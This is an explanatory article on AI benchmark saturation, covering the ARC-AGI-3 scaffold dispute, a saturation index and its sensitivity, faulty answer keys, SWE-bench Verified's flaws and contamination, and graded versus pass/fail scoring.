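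The adapter provides the two features OpenAI had asked for. With the adapter, Astra did better with its reasoning turned off than at maximum effort in the standard scaffold.

Many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, which came from the standard scaffold. TNW admits it made this mistake in its launch coverage. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

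ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which scaffold people should use to compare models. ARC Prize argues that a standard scaffold treats all companies alike, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI argues that evaluations should use the same settings that customers get in its products. The 99.9% score is the better measure of what Astra can do for a customer, because the adapter uses features that any developer can switch on. The standard scaffold is better for comparing models from different companies or different years, although it puts models at a disadvantage if their developers trained them to rely on their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize now reports both scores and says it is not claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

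We also can't conclude from the 99.9% that Astra is better at these games than its competitors are with good scaffolds of their own. Strands Agents, the maker of an open-source kit for building agents, reports that Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 went from 30.16% to 99.95% in its scaffold. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and developers could use the 25 games open for practice to tune a scaffold to this type of puzzle. But if the result holds up, two models that are 32 points apart in the standard scaffold are practically tied when each has a scaffold that suits it.

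## What saturation is and how it is measured

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's adapter, so a better model could gain at most 0.1 percentage points with the same adapter. Most people would call the benchmark saturated under those conditions. But people also use the word for benchmarks on which the best models score 80% or 90%, because "saturation" has at least three meanings.

### Human level, the maximum score, and ties at the top

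Some people call a benchmark saturated once models match human performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview about a yearly AI report, mentions a test of questions about images on which the best model scored 84.3% and people about 80%. The test could still show which of two later models was better if one scored 88% and the other 95%.

This is one reason *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) doesn't define saturation by human performance. Another is that human scores are often missing or inconsistently measured.

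The second meaning of saturation is a score close to the maximum. The same interview cites ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, where the best score was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points in 2022. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) sets the threshold at 90%. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but models can still differ a lot above it. A model that scores 98% makes less than a quarter as many mistakes as one that scores 91%, and on a test with thousands of items that gap could not be chance.

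The real maximum may also be below 100%. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) point out that even an ideal model might never get a perfect score if some of the official answers are wrong. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best scores over time to estimate roughly where they will level off. The estimates were 94% for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, 92% for GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA questions, and an impossible 104% for HumanEval. Each curve used 10 data points or fewer.

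In the third sense, a benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the top models. Akhtar and colleagues use this sense, which matters most for comparing models. An item stops being informative once every leading model solves it, because it then adds the same amount to each of their scores. Esposito and Zhang explain that the share of items that still separate models shrinks as models improve. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies the idea to single items, and counts an item as saturated when the three best models of the previous half-year all solve it.

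Saturation in this sense depends on which models are tested. *SimGuide* (2026) used the SimBench benchmark to compare ways of giving an AI agent information about its user's preferences. With Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly weak model, the benchmark detected differences in all five comparisons. With GPT-4o it detected differences in three, and with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only two, because several methods got perfect scores on most tasks.

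Researchers in other fields use other definitions. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) calls a robotics benchmark saturated when the best control program can be expected to succeed at least half the time on 90% of the tasks. By this definition, three of the benchmarks it covers are saturated and only one, RoboDojo, is not. But a benchmark would count as saturated if the best program succeeded 55% of the time on every task, even though the benchmark could still easily distinguish that program from one that succeeded 95% of the time. A claim that a benchmark is saturated is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

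### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling, they call this stagnation.

A better model can't stand out on a saturated benchmark, but it might on a stagnated one. Akhtar and Reuel's (2026) slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation. Models were stuck at similar scores on its puzzles until new kinds of model did better.

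Jumps in benchmark scores after a plateau were fairly common in the past. Ott and colleagues collected results for 3,765 image and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that tracked record scores. They describe three possible reasons for a plateau: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores have reached a real ceiling. They then used a program to sort 1,079 curves of record scores into three groups by shape. Scores mostly kept rising in the group of 460, rose early and then levelled off in the group of 378, and stayed fairly flat before jumping in the group of 241.

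Of the 619 curves with a plateau, about 39% had a later jump. The true share might be higher, since some of the flat curves may have jumped after the data ended. But the website had only about a third of published record results, and a curve can look flat because records are missing. The data also predate today's large language models. I would not use the 39% as a forecast, but it is a good reason not to assume that a plateau is permanent.

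Some benchmarks may have a real ceiling well below 100%, even with a perfect answer key. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) argues that no model can be fully reliable when the question doesn't determine the answer. More context would fix a question like "Who is the president?", which doesn't name a country, but it wouldn't settle which moving story about a lighthouse is best, because readers have different tastes.

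Majumdar looked for this pattern in Akhtar and colleagues' data and added seven writing benchmarks. On maths benchmarks where the top models were close together, the best scores were nearly perfect. On most of the writing benchmarks, and on the question-answering benchmarks Natural Questions and QuAC, the top models tied well below the maximum.

This fits the theory, but it would also fit ordinary stagnation, or judges who can't tell good writing from very good writing. Giving the same questions to several experts could test the explanation. If the experts independently agree on only 80% of the answers, a tie at 79% is probably close to the ceiling, but if they agree on 98%, the models still have a lot of room to improve.

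### How the saturation index works

Akhtar and colleagues built an index that compares the gap between the top models with the noise in their scores. It has five steps:

1. Take the five best scores on the benchmark, from s₁ (the best) to s₅, as fractions.
2. Replace the number of items, n, with a smaller "effective" number, √n.
3. Calculate the standard error of the difference between the best and the fifth score: SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n).
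4. Divide the gap by this error: R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
5. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1: S = exp(−R²).

If the five models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, S falls towards 0. The paper labels values below 0.01 "very low" saturation, 0.01 to 0.3 "low", 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", 0.7 to 0.9 "high", and 0.9 and above "very high".

Suppose a benchmark has 198 items. The best model answers 186 correctly, or 94%, and the fifth-best answers 180, or 91%. The effective number of items is √198, or 14.1. The standard error is √((0.94 × 0.06 + 0.91 × 0.09)/14.1), or 0.099, which is almost 10 percentage points. The gap between the two models is 3 points, so R is 0.30 and S is 0.91, which falls in the index's "very high" saturation category.

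If the scores stay the same but the formula uses all 198 items, the standard error falls to 0.026, R rises to 1.14 and S drops to 0.28, which puts the same benchmark in the "low" saturation category.

Akhtar and colleagues introduced the square root, which is not a standard statistical correction, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. If they used the full number of items, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would rarely count as saturated. To see how much the square root matters, I recalculated the index for the five benchmarks the paper uses as examples.

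| Benchmark | Items | Gap between best and fifth, in points | Published index | Index with all items counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |
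| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |

All five get a different label. Akhtar and colleagues found much the same across all 60 benchmarks in their sensitivity analysis. When they used the full number of items, the ranking from least to most saturated barely changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept their label. Even using the top three models instead of the top five changed the label of about half of them. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing how saturated benchmarks are, but a label such as "high" depends heavily on how the index is calculated.

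### Is the full number of items better?

Counting all the items would not by itself fix the index, because the usual formula leaves out some of the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the true error is about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported one. In the 198-item example, that gives an index between 0.63 and 0.81, which is "moderate" or "high". The square root makes the error 3.75 times as large in this example, so it seems to adjust the error in the right direction but by too much.

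Using the full number has another problem. The index compares the best and worst of five scores, which will differ by luck alone. If five models were equally good and their errors were independent, R would typically be about 1.6 with all items counted. That gives an index of about 0.07, so a benchmark on which the top five models were truly tied would usually be labelled "low saturation". Using the square root instead happens to offset this.

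In one respect, though, the index overstates the noise, because its formula treats the two models' results as independent even though both models answered the same questions. Miller recommends comparing such results item by item, and the 198-item example shows why. The best model missed 12 questions and the fifth-best missed 18. Suppose the fifth-best model missed the same 12 questions and six more. The models then differ on only six questions, all of which the best model got right. If each model were equally likely to be the one that answered correctly, a split that uneven would happen about 3% of the time. But if they missed completely different questions, they differ on 30, of which the best model got 18 right and the fifth-best got 12. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 36% of the time.

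The same pair of scores can therefore be fairly good evidence that two models differ, or almost no evidence. Leaderboards usually publish only the averages, so a reader can't tell which. Researchers who can run the models themselves can measure the difference much more precisely. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, with paired results, averaging over repeated answers cut the standard error on HumanEval from about 4 points to 1 or 2. A benchmark that looks saturated on a leaderboard may still distinguish between models in a careful experiment.

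The index also has no term for how close the scores are to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues treat the best observed score as the ceiling, so the top model always reaches it. This is why LiveBench, with a top score of about 79%, gets a higher index than MATH-500, where the best model scores 99.2%. For a given gap and number of items, the index is higher in the middle of the scale than near the top, because scores near 50% are noisier. In the 198-item example, moving the two scores to 51.5% and 48.5% would raise the index from 0.91 to about 0.97.

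Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that LiveBench looks more like stagnation than saturation, and that the two are hard to separate in practice. The "saturation index" therefore measures ties between models, and the scores are also needed to tell whether a benchmark is saturated as the paper defines it.

A simpler measure is the spread of the top scores, without any adjustment for noise. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found that the five models with the highest SWE-bench scores were within 1.3 points of each other on that benchmark but spread over 9.1 points on GPQA. Part of this difference comes from how the models were chosen, because selecting models for high SWE-bench scores narrows the spread of those scores but has much less effect on their GPQA scores. A fairer comparison would use the top five on each benchmark, as Akhtar and colleagues do, or choose the models without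 looking at either score.

### What Akhtar and colleagues found

Akhtar and colleagues collected benchmarks mainly from 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and from highly cited papers. They kept only text benchmarks with clear scoring rules and reasonably current leaderboards, and added others to fill gaps. Of the final 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

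The "nearly half" result is less solid than it sounds. The 29 include benchmarks like LiveBench that have only stagnated. The number also depends on using the square root of the item count, since using the full count would lower the index of every benchmark whose top scores differ at all. I think it is safer to conclude that close top scores are common among the benchmarks developers like to report.

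The paper's abstract claims that saturation increases with a benchmark's age, that expert-made benchmarks resist it better, and that keeping the test data private doesn't help. The evidence for these claims is weaker than the abstract suggests.

Among benchmarks released within the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The paper reports that this trend was not statistically significant. If each of its three age groups had about 20 benchmarks, the standard error of the difference would be about 16 points, larger than the 11.6-point difference. However, age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that considered many properties at once.

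Age could well have a larger effect than the raw figures suggest. Akhtar and colleagues left out benchmarks without current leaderboards, and researchers may be most likely to abandon an old benchmark once it is saturated. If so, the old benchmarks that remained would be unusually resistant to saturation.

**Private tests.** Only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test data. Even if two of the four were saturated, the 95% interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 15% to 85%. This sample is too small to show whether private tests delay saturation a lot or not at all, so it can't support the statement in Akhtar and Reuel's slides that they have "no protective effect".

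Keeping a benchmark's questions private helps stop models from memorising the answers, but it probably won't prevent saturation, because models can still get better at the task. A private set of school maths problems would also saturate once models had learned to do school maths, though high scores on it would be more trustworthy than those on a public set.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced ones were also older on average. Akhtar and colleagues say that expert-made benchmarks were less saturated at comparable ages, though age remains a confounding factor. They mention BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as one that has lasted. Expert questions may also be harder. If so, expert-made benchmarks last longer because models start further from the ceiling, and a crowdsourced benchmark of equal difficulty might last just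 as long.

The study also found that larger test sets had lower saturation. This is partly built into the index, whose formula includes the number of items. With top scores of 94% and 91%, a benchmark with 198 items gets an index of 0.91, and one with 10,000 items gets 0.52. The regression could therefore have found a link between size and saturation even if size had no effect on the models' scores. The advice to use larger tests is still right, since they can detect smaller differences between models.

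The comparison of answer formats is more reliable. The study had 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, and 31 with open answers. The two groups were similar in age and showed no meaningful difference in saturation. A comparison of groups this size could easily miss a difference of 10 or 20 percentage points, but the result is evidence against the idea that replacing multiple choice with open answers will keep a benchmark useful for much longer.

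Multilingual benchmarks at first seemed more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which the authors think explains most of the difference.

All these results depend on which scores developers choose to publish. The five MATH-500 scores in the study came from models that are now old, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score for MATH-500 or MMLU. That may be because the benchmarks are saturated, but developers can also skip a benchmark to save money or withhold an unflattering score. A missing score is therefore weak evidence of saturation, and it prevents outsiders from checking whether the newest models are still tied.

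### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation isn't bad in itself. Suppose a school wants an AI tutor that can solve problems like those in GSM8K, and five models all score 98%. The benchmark can no longer rank them, but if the scores are valid, all five are good enough at the maths, and the school can choose the cheapest or the one that explains things best.

Akhtar and Reuel regard the same scores on a flawed benchmark as the worst case, because people may believe that a question about AI's abilities is settled when it isn't. The school, for example, might buy a tutor that had memorised the problems.

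The average score doesn't distinguish between these cases, but checks such as reading the remaining failures can. If a model misses 10 problems out of 500 and the official answers to all 10 turn out to be wrong, the model has probably reached the true ceiling. But if the official answers are right and all 10 failures are among the test's only 12 geometry problems, the model has a serious weakness despite scoring 98%. Akhtar and colleagues recommend reporting results for such subgroups separately.

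Another check is to test models on new problems of the same kind. The best models passed this check for GSM8K, but GPT-6 Astra's much lower score on the rebuilt ExploitBench casts doubt on its perfect score on the original.

Evaluators can also reword the questions and run them several times. A model that has mastered a task should rarely fail because of a small change in wording. Akhtar and colleagues cite a finding by Ashury-Tahan and others that models become much less sensitive to such changes as benchmarks saturate. This suggests that high scores often reflect real ability, although a model that had learned many versions of the same questions might pass this check too.

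Models that tie on a task can still differ in general capability, even if they have all really mastered it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested this by giving AI judges only transcripts of problems that models had solved correctly. By comparing the transcripts in pairs, the judges predicted how well the models would do on harder problems, with about a fifth of the error of a method that used only the saturated scores. The method was less reliable for maths and science than for coding and cybersecurity. It also underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, because the judges had been calibrated on models that worked differently.

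## Faulty tests and pass/fail grading

Models can tie at the top of a benchmark because of how it is scored, even if its tasks could reveal differences between them. This happens when official answers are wrong, or when adequate and excellent work get the same mark. Faulty scoring can also make every model's score too low.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on six of them. A model that knows every answer scores 94%, and one that misses only four questions, all among the other 94, scores 90%. Each appears to have made six more mistakes than it did. On a four-option question with a wrong key, random guessing even does better than knowing the answer, because it earns the point a quarter of the time and a perfect model never does.

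Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, contain errors. They had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects. Some of the faulty questions have the wrong official answer, while others are unclear, or have no correct option or more than one. A perfect model would still get some of these right by working out what the question writer meant, so the highest achievable score is probably a little above 93.5%. This fits well with Krakauer's growth curve for MMLU, which levels off at 94%.

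Error rates varied widely by subject. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty. When Gema and colleagues scored only the valid questions, Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 57% to 93% and its rank rose from 16th to joint first. The new ranking isn't very reliable either, because only 43 questions were left and a single question separated first place from fifth.

Very hard benchmarks may have more errors, since few people can check the answers. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 corrected 135 of them and removed another 12. Together these were 42% of the benchmark.

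Errors also spread because developers often build new benchmarks from old ones. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical model of 114 AI models' results to find suspicious items in seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% were faulty. One model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, versus 38% for similar models, so it may have learned the benchmarks' mistakes. For the same reason, a score higher than a model would get by answering every question correctly can be a warning sign.

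Audits that use AI models can miss errors too. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, describes an audit in which three leading models reviewed questions that a first screening had selected. The screening couldn't detect a faulty question if every model it used gave the official answer.

### When the model is right and the key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right.

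The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra was right every time. If there were four such problems, the original answer key would have given Astra 90% instead of 98%. The one problem Astra still failed had an intended solution that involved a play on the question's wording.

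Checking the answer key only where a model disagrees with it can miss errors that the model shares. Shared errors are unlikely here because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, although some experts had used AI to help solve their problems. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the same problems, but each model had only one run, so the three-problem difference could easily be chance.

In a larger audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists classified 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or official answers, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. In one grading error, a model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the official answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the grading program compared how the expressions were written and gave no credit.

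After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79%. The increase probably overstates the effect of the errors. The physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, and removed 86 of the 202 physics questions. Removing questions that a model fails raises its score whether or not it would have passed them with a correct answer key. The original 47% is about 95 right answers, which would be 82% of the remaining 116 questions.

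The result for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is more convincing. The physicists reviewed all 50 questions regardless of the model's answers, repaired 29 and removed only one. Under the same grading method, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%. The repairs could have made some questions easier, though the physicists tried to add only what was needed for a unique answer. In a similar repair to another benchmark, they specified a convention that changed the correct energy by a factor of four.

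### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to fix a faulty benchmark. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had vague problem descriptions and tests that could reject correct solutions. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of its problems, with three checking each one, and kept 500. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company wanted to track how well models could do software engineering on their own, as part of its policy on severe risks from AI. Epoch AI later estimated that only 5% to 10% of the 500 problems were flawed.

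By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow and insisted on details of one particular solution.
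- 18.8% had tests that were too wide and checked for things the description didn't mention.
- 5.1% had other flaws.

In one task with narrow tests, the model had to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution failed if it used another. A task with wide tests came from a code change that had fixed three separate bugs. The description mentioned only one, but the tests covered all three.

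The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the benchmark. If they were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, only slightly above the best score. But models did pass some of them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

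OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they remembered. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem's description and official fix when given little more than the problem's identification number. This is good evidence that the models saw some of the problems or solutions in training, but OpenAI didn't report how many problems were affected or how much the exposure raised scores.

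The tests also accepted bad solutions. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added tests for code that the original tests had missed. They also generated plausible but incorrect solutions and wrote tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the previously passing solutions from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Some of the new tests might themselves be too strict, but maintainers in METR's study also rejected many solutions that had passed the original tests.

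METR's maintainers found very few correct solutions among those that had failed. Their check was small, and its result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, in which engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, whether or not they had actually done so. A narrow test doesn't change the result if the model's solution is wrong anyway.

The two kinds of error may partly cancel out in the average score. The lenient tests added almost 17 points to the leading agent's score, while the flawed problems could have lowered a model's score by up to 16. A score of about 79% could therefore be roughly right by accident, even though many individual pass/fail results were wrong.

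In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after a later audit led it to estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had already reached 80.3%, so models must have been passing some of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks had tests that accepted incomplete solutions. Others had unstated requirements, which models may have guessed or remembered.

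### What a single pass/fail mark leaves out

Even a correct test can discard useful information. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 is to speed up a slow database query. The test measures how long the new query takes, but only records whether the time is below a threshold. A query that barely passes gets the same mark as one that is ten times faster.

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) reanalysed results from eight benchmarks and found that pass/fail marks are too coarse to separate models with similar scores. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified were within 3.6 points of each other, and adjacent agents were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, which is one or two problems out of 500. Correcting the scores with Yu and colleagues' stronger tests reversed 8 of 18 adjacent pairs among the top 30. Deleting the same share of passes at random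 reversed about as many, so the order of adjacent agents was mostly noise. Better tests and more tasks would help separate them.

Pass/fail grading also gives no credit for beating the standard. Dong and colleagues showed this with ALE-Bench, which has 40 programming contest problems where competitors look for the best solution they can find. Under the official contest scoring, the top ten models fell into three statistically distinct groups. When a pass meant matching the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and all ten were statistically tied.

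A higher pass mark didn't solve the problem. The researchers compared several scoring rules on 46 models released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later:

| Scoring rule | Distinct groups among the later top ten | Earlier models that scored zero on every problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pass for matching the median human | 1 | 9% |
| Pass for matching the contest winner | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models | 1 | 0% |
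| Graded score | 3 | 0% |

The graded score depends on how far a solution improves on a baseline, compared with how far a human or expert reference does:

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)))

J is the measured quantity, such as a program's speed. J_base is its baseline value, and J_ref is its reference value. G is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 if it isn't. A solution scores 0 if it only matches the baseline and 1 if it matches the reference, up to a maximum of 3.

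Suppose an expert made a program four times as fast, and several agents try the same task:

| Speed compared with the original program | Pass/fail mark | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 times | 1 | 1 |
| 8 times | 1 | 1.5 |
| 64 times | 1 | 3 |
| 256 times | 1 | 3 |
| 256 times, but with wrong output | 0 | 0 |

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of speed adds half a point until the score reaches 3. Without the logarithm, a few tasks with enormous improvements would dominate the average. The limit of 3 matters when the expert barely improved on the baseline. If the expert had made the program only 0.1% faster, an agent that doubled the program's speed would score almost 700 without the limit.

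The ALE-Bench result shows how much information a pass/fail mark can lose, but the benchmark's official score was already graded, so the result doesn't show that grading can separate models on a saturated benchmark. Dong and colleagues came closer to testing this on Terminal-Bench. They reran 13 tasks with four models and recorded the quantities that the tests normally discard. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail marks. On one task that all three passed every time, Opus 5's solutions typically achieved a speed-up of 10.9 times, while the other two models' solutions typically achieved 1.3 times, about the same as the reference solution.

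The evidence for an overall ranking was much weaker. Opus 5 and Gemini were the only tied pair that differed on the recorded quantities, and that difference disappeared among passing runs. Each model had only three attempts per task.

Graded scoring also helps only with certain benchmarks. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail marks already separated the top models, and the graded score separated them slightly less well. Many tasks have no natural quantity to grade. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compare a number with a threshold, and the researchers found none in a sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Even when a task has a number to grade, improving it may not matter to users. If a database query already takes a hundredth of a second, few people would notice if it ran ten times faster.

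### Small budgets, weak scaffolds and refusals

A model usually gets zero for a task whether it gives a wrong answer, runs out of budget or refuses to try. Low scores can therefore understate what models are able to do, even with perfect tests.

On FrontierMath, Epoch AI ends an attempt after 1,000,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Once a model has used 660,000, it has to submit an answer in its next message, so a model that needed twice as many tokens would fail. In Chandra and colleagues' physics test, Opus 5.5 got no credit for one problem because it kept hitting its output limit, although it solved the same problem in a separate run without web access.

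Budgets matter even more for very hard tasks. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave models $300 for each of 68 unsolved maths problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). The equal budget makes the comparison fair, but Astra might solve more with $3,000 per problem.

A weak scaffold can have a similar effect, as the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 showed. On SWE-bench Verified, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that the same model's score could vary by up to 29.8 points between scaffolds. That is more than the whole spread among the top 30 entries, so a low score may reflect a poor scaffold more than a poor model.

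Refusals are most likely to matter on tests of dangerous abilities, because developers train models to decline some requests about subjects such as weapons and hacking. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 80% of the other 90. Its score of 72% fairly measures what an ordinary user would get. But if it could also have solved 80% of the tasks it refused, the score understates what someone could do with the model after getting around its safeguards.

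## How saturated benchmarks are replaced

Corrected answer keys and graded scoring can keep a benchmark useful for longer. But once models can do nearly all of its tasks, researchers need harder ones. The replacement benchmarks have often tested a different ability as well as a harder version of the old one.

### From GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

GLUE, from 2018, has nine tasks about ordinary English sentences, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models passed its human baseline in about a year. Its successor, SuperGLUE, used harder tasks of a similar kind, and models overtook people on it within 18 months, according to a paper that Esposito and Zhang cite. Researchers then turned to exam questions:

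| Benchmark | Introduced | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 44% (GPT-3, 2020) | 86% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| GPQA | 2023 | 39% (GPT-4, 2023) | 96.0% on GPQA Diamond (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Below 10% (leading models, 2025) | 65.0% with tools (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) |

The 2026 scores come from OpenAI's launch post for Astra, which lists six models between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. The standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, so the scores are weak evidence of which model is best. Krakauer's growth curve levelled off at 92%, below Astra's score, so that estimate of the ceiling was too low.

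Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an "Intelligence Index" and removes those that are no longer useful. According to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in January 2026, GPQA Diamond in September and Humanity's Last Exam in October. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam still had room to improve. Its replacement, HLE-Diamond, is a refined set of 1,000 questions, so faulty questions were probably one reason for the change.

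These tests measure different abilities, so they don't form a single scale. GLUE mostly requires understanding everyday sentences, while Humanity's Last Exam requires specialist knowledge that most educated people lack. A model that scores 90% on GLUE and 10% on Humanity's Last Exam may be excellent at reading and poor at organic chemistry.

### ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

Each puzzle in the first version of ARC-AGI shows a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a rule, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o had reached 5% by 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, according to the benchmark's creator, François Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public practice puzzles.

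ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and a set of games, ARC-AGI-3, on 25 March 2026. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best of four leading models scored 0.37%, according to Particle News' *ARC-AGI-3 launch exposes sharp gap between humans and top AI models*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. In early September, just over five months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same standard scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter.

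The older versions are still useful for weaker models, as these scores from ARC Prize's *Results* page show:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | October 2026 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | October 2026 | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.2% |

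The ARC-AGI-3 scores may come from different scaffolds. Even so, someone choosing between two small, cheap models would learn more from ARC-AGI-2, where their scores are far apart, than from ARC-AGI-3, where both score near the bottom.

FrontierMath also gained a harder level. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4, which Epoch AI completed in June 2025, has research-level problems. On the original Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in late 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in early 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, which is consistent with missing one problem out of 41.

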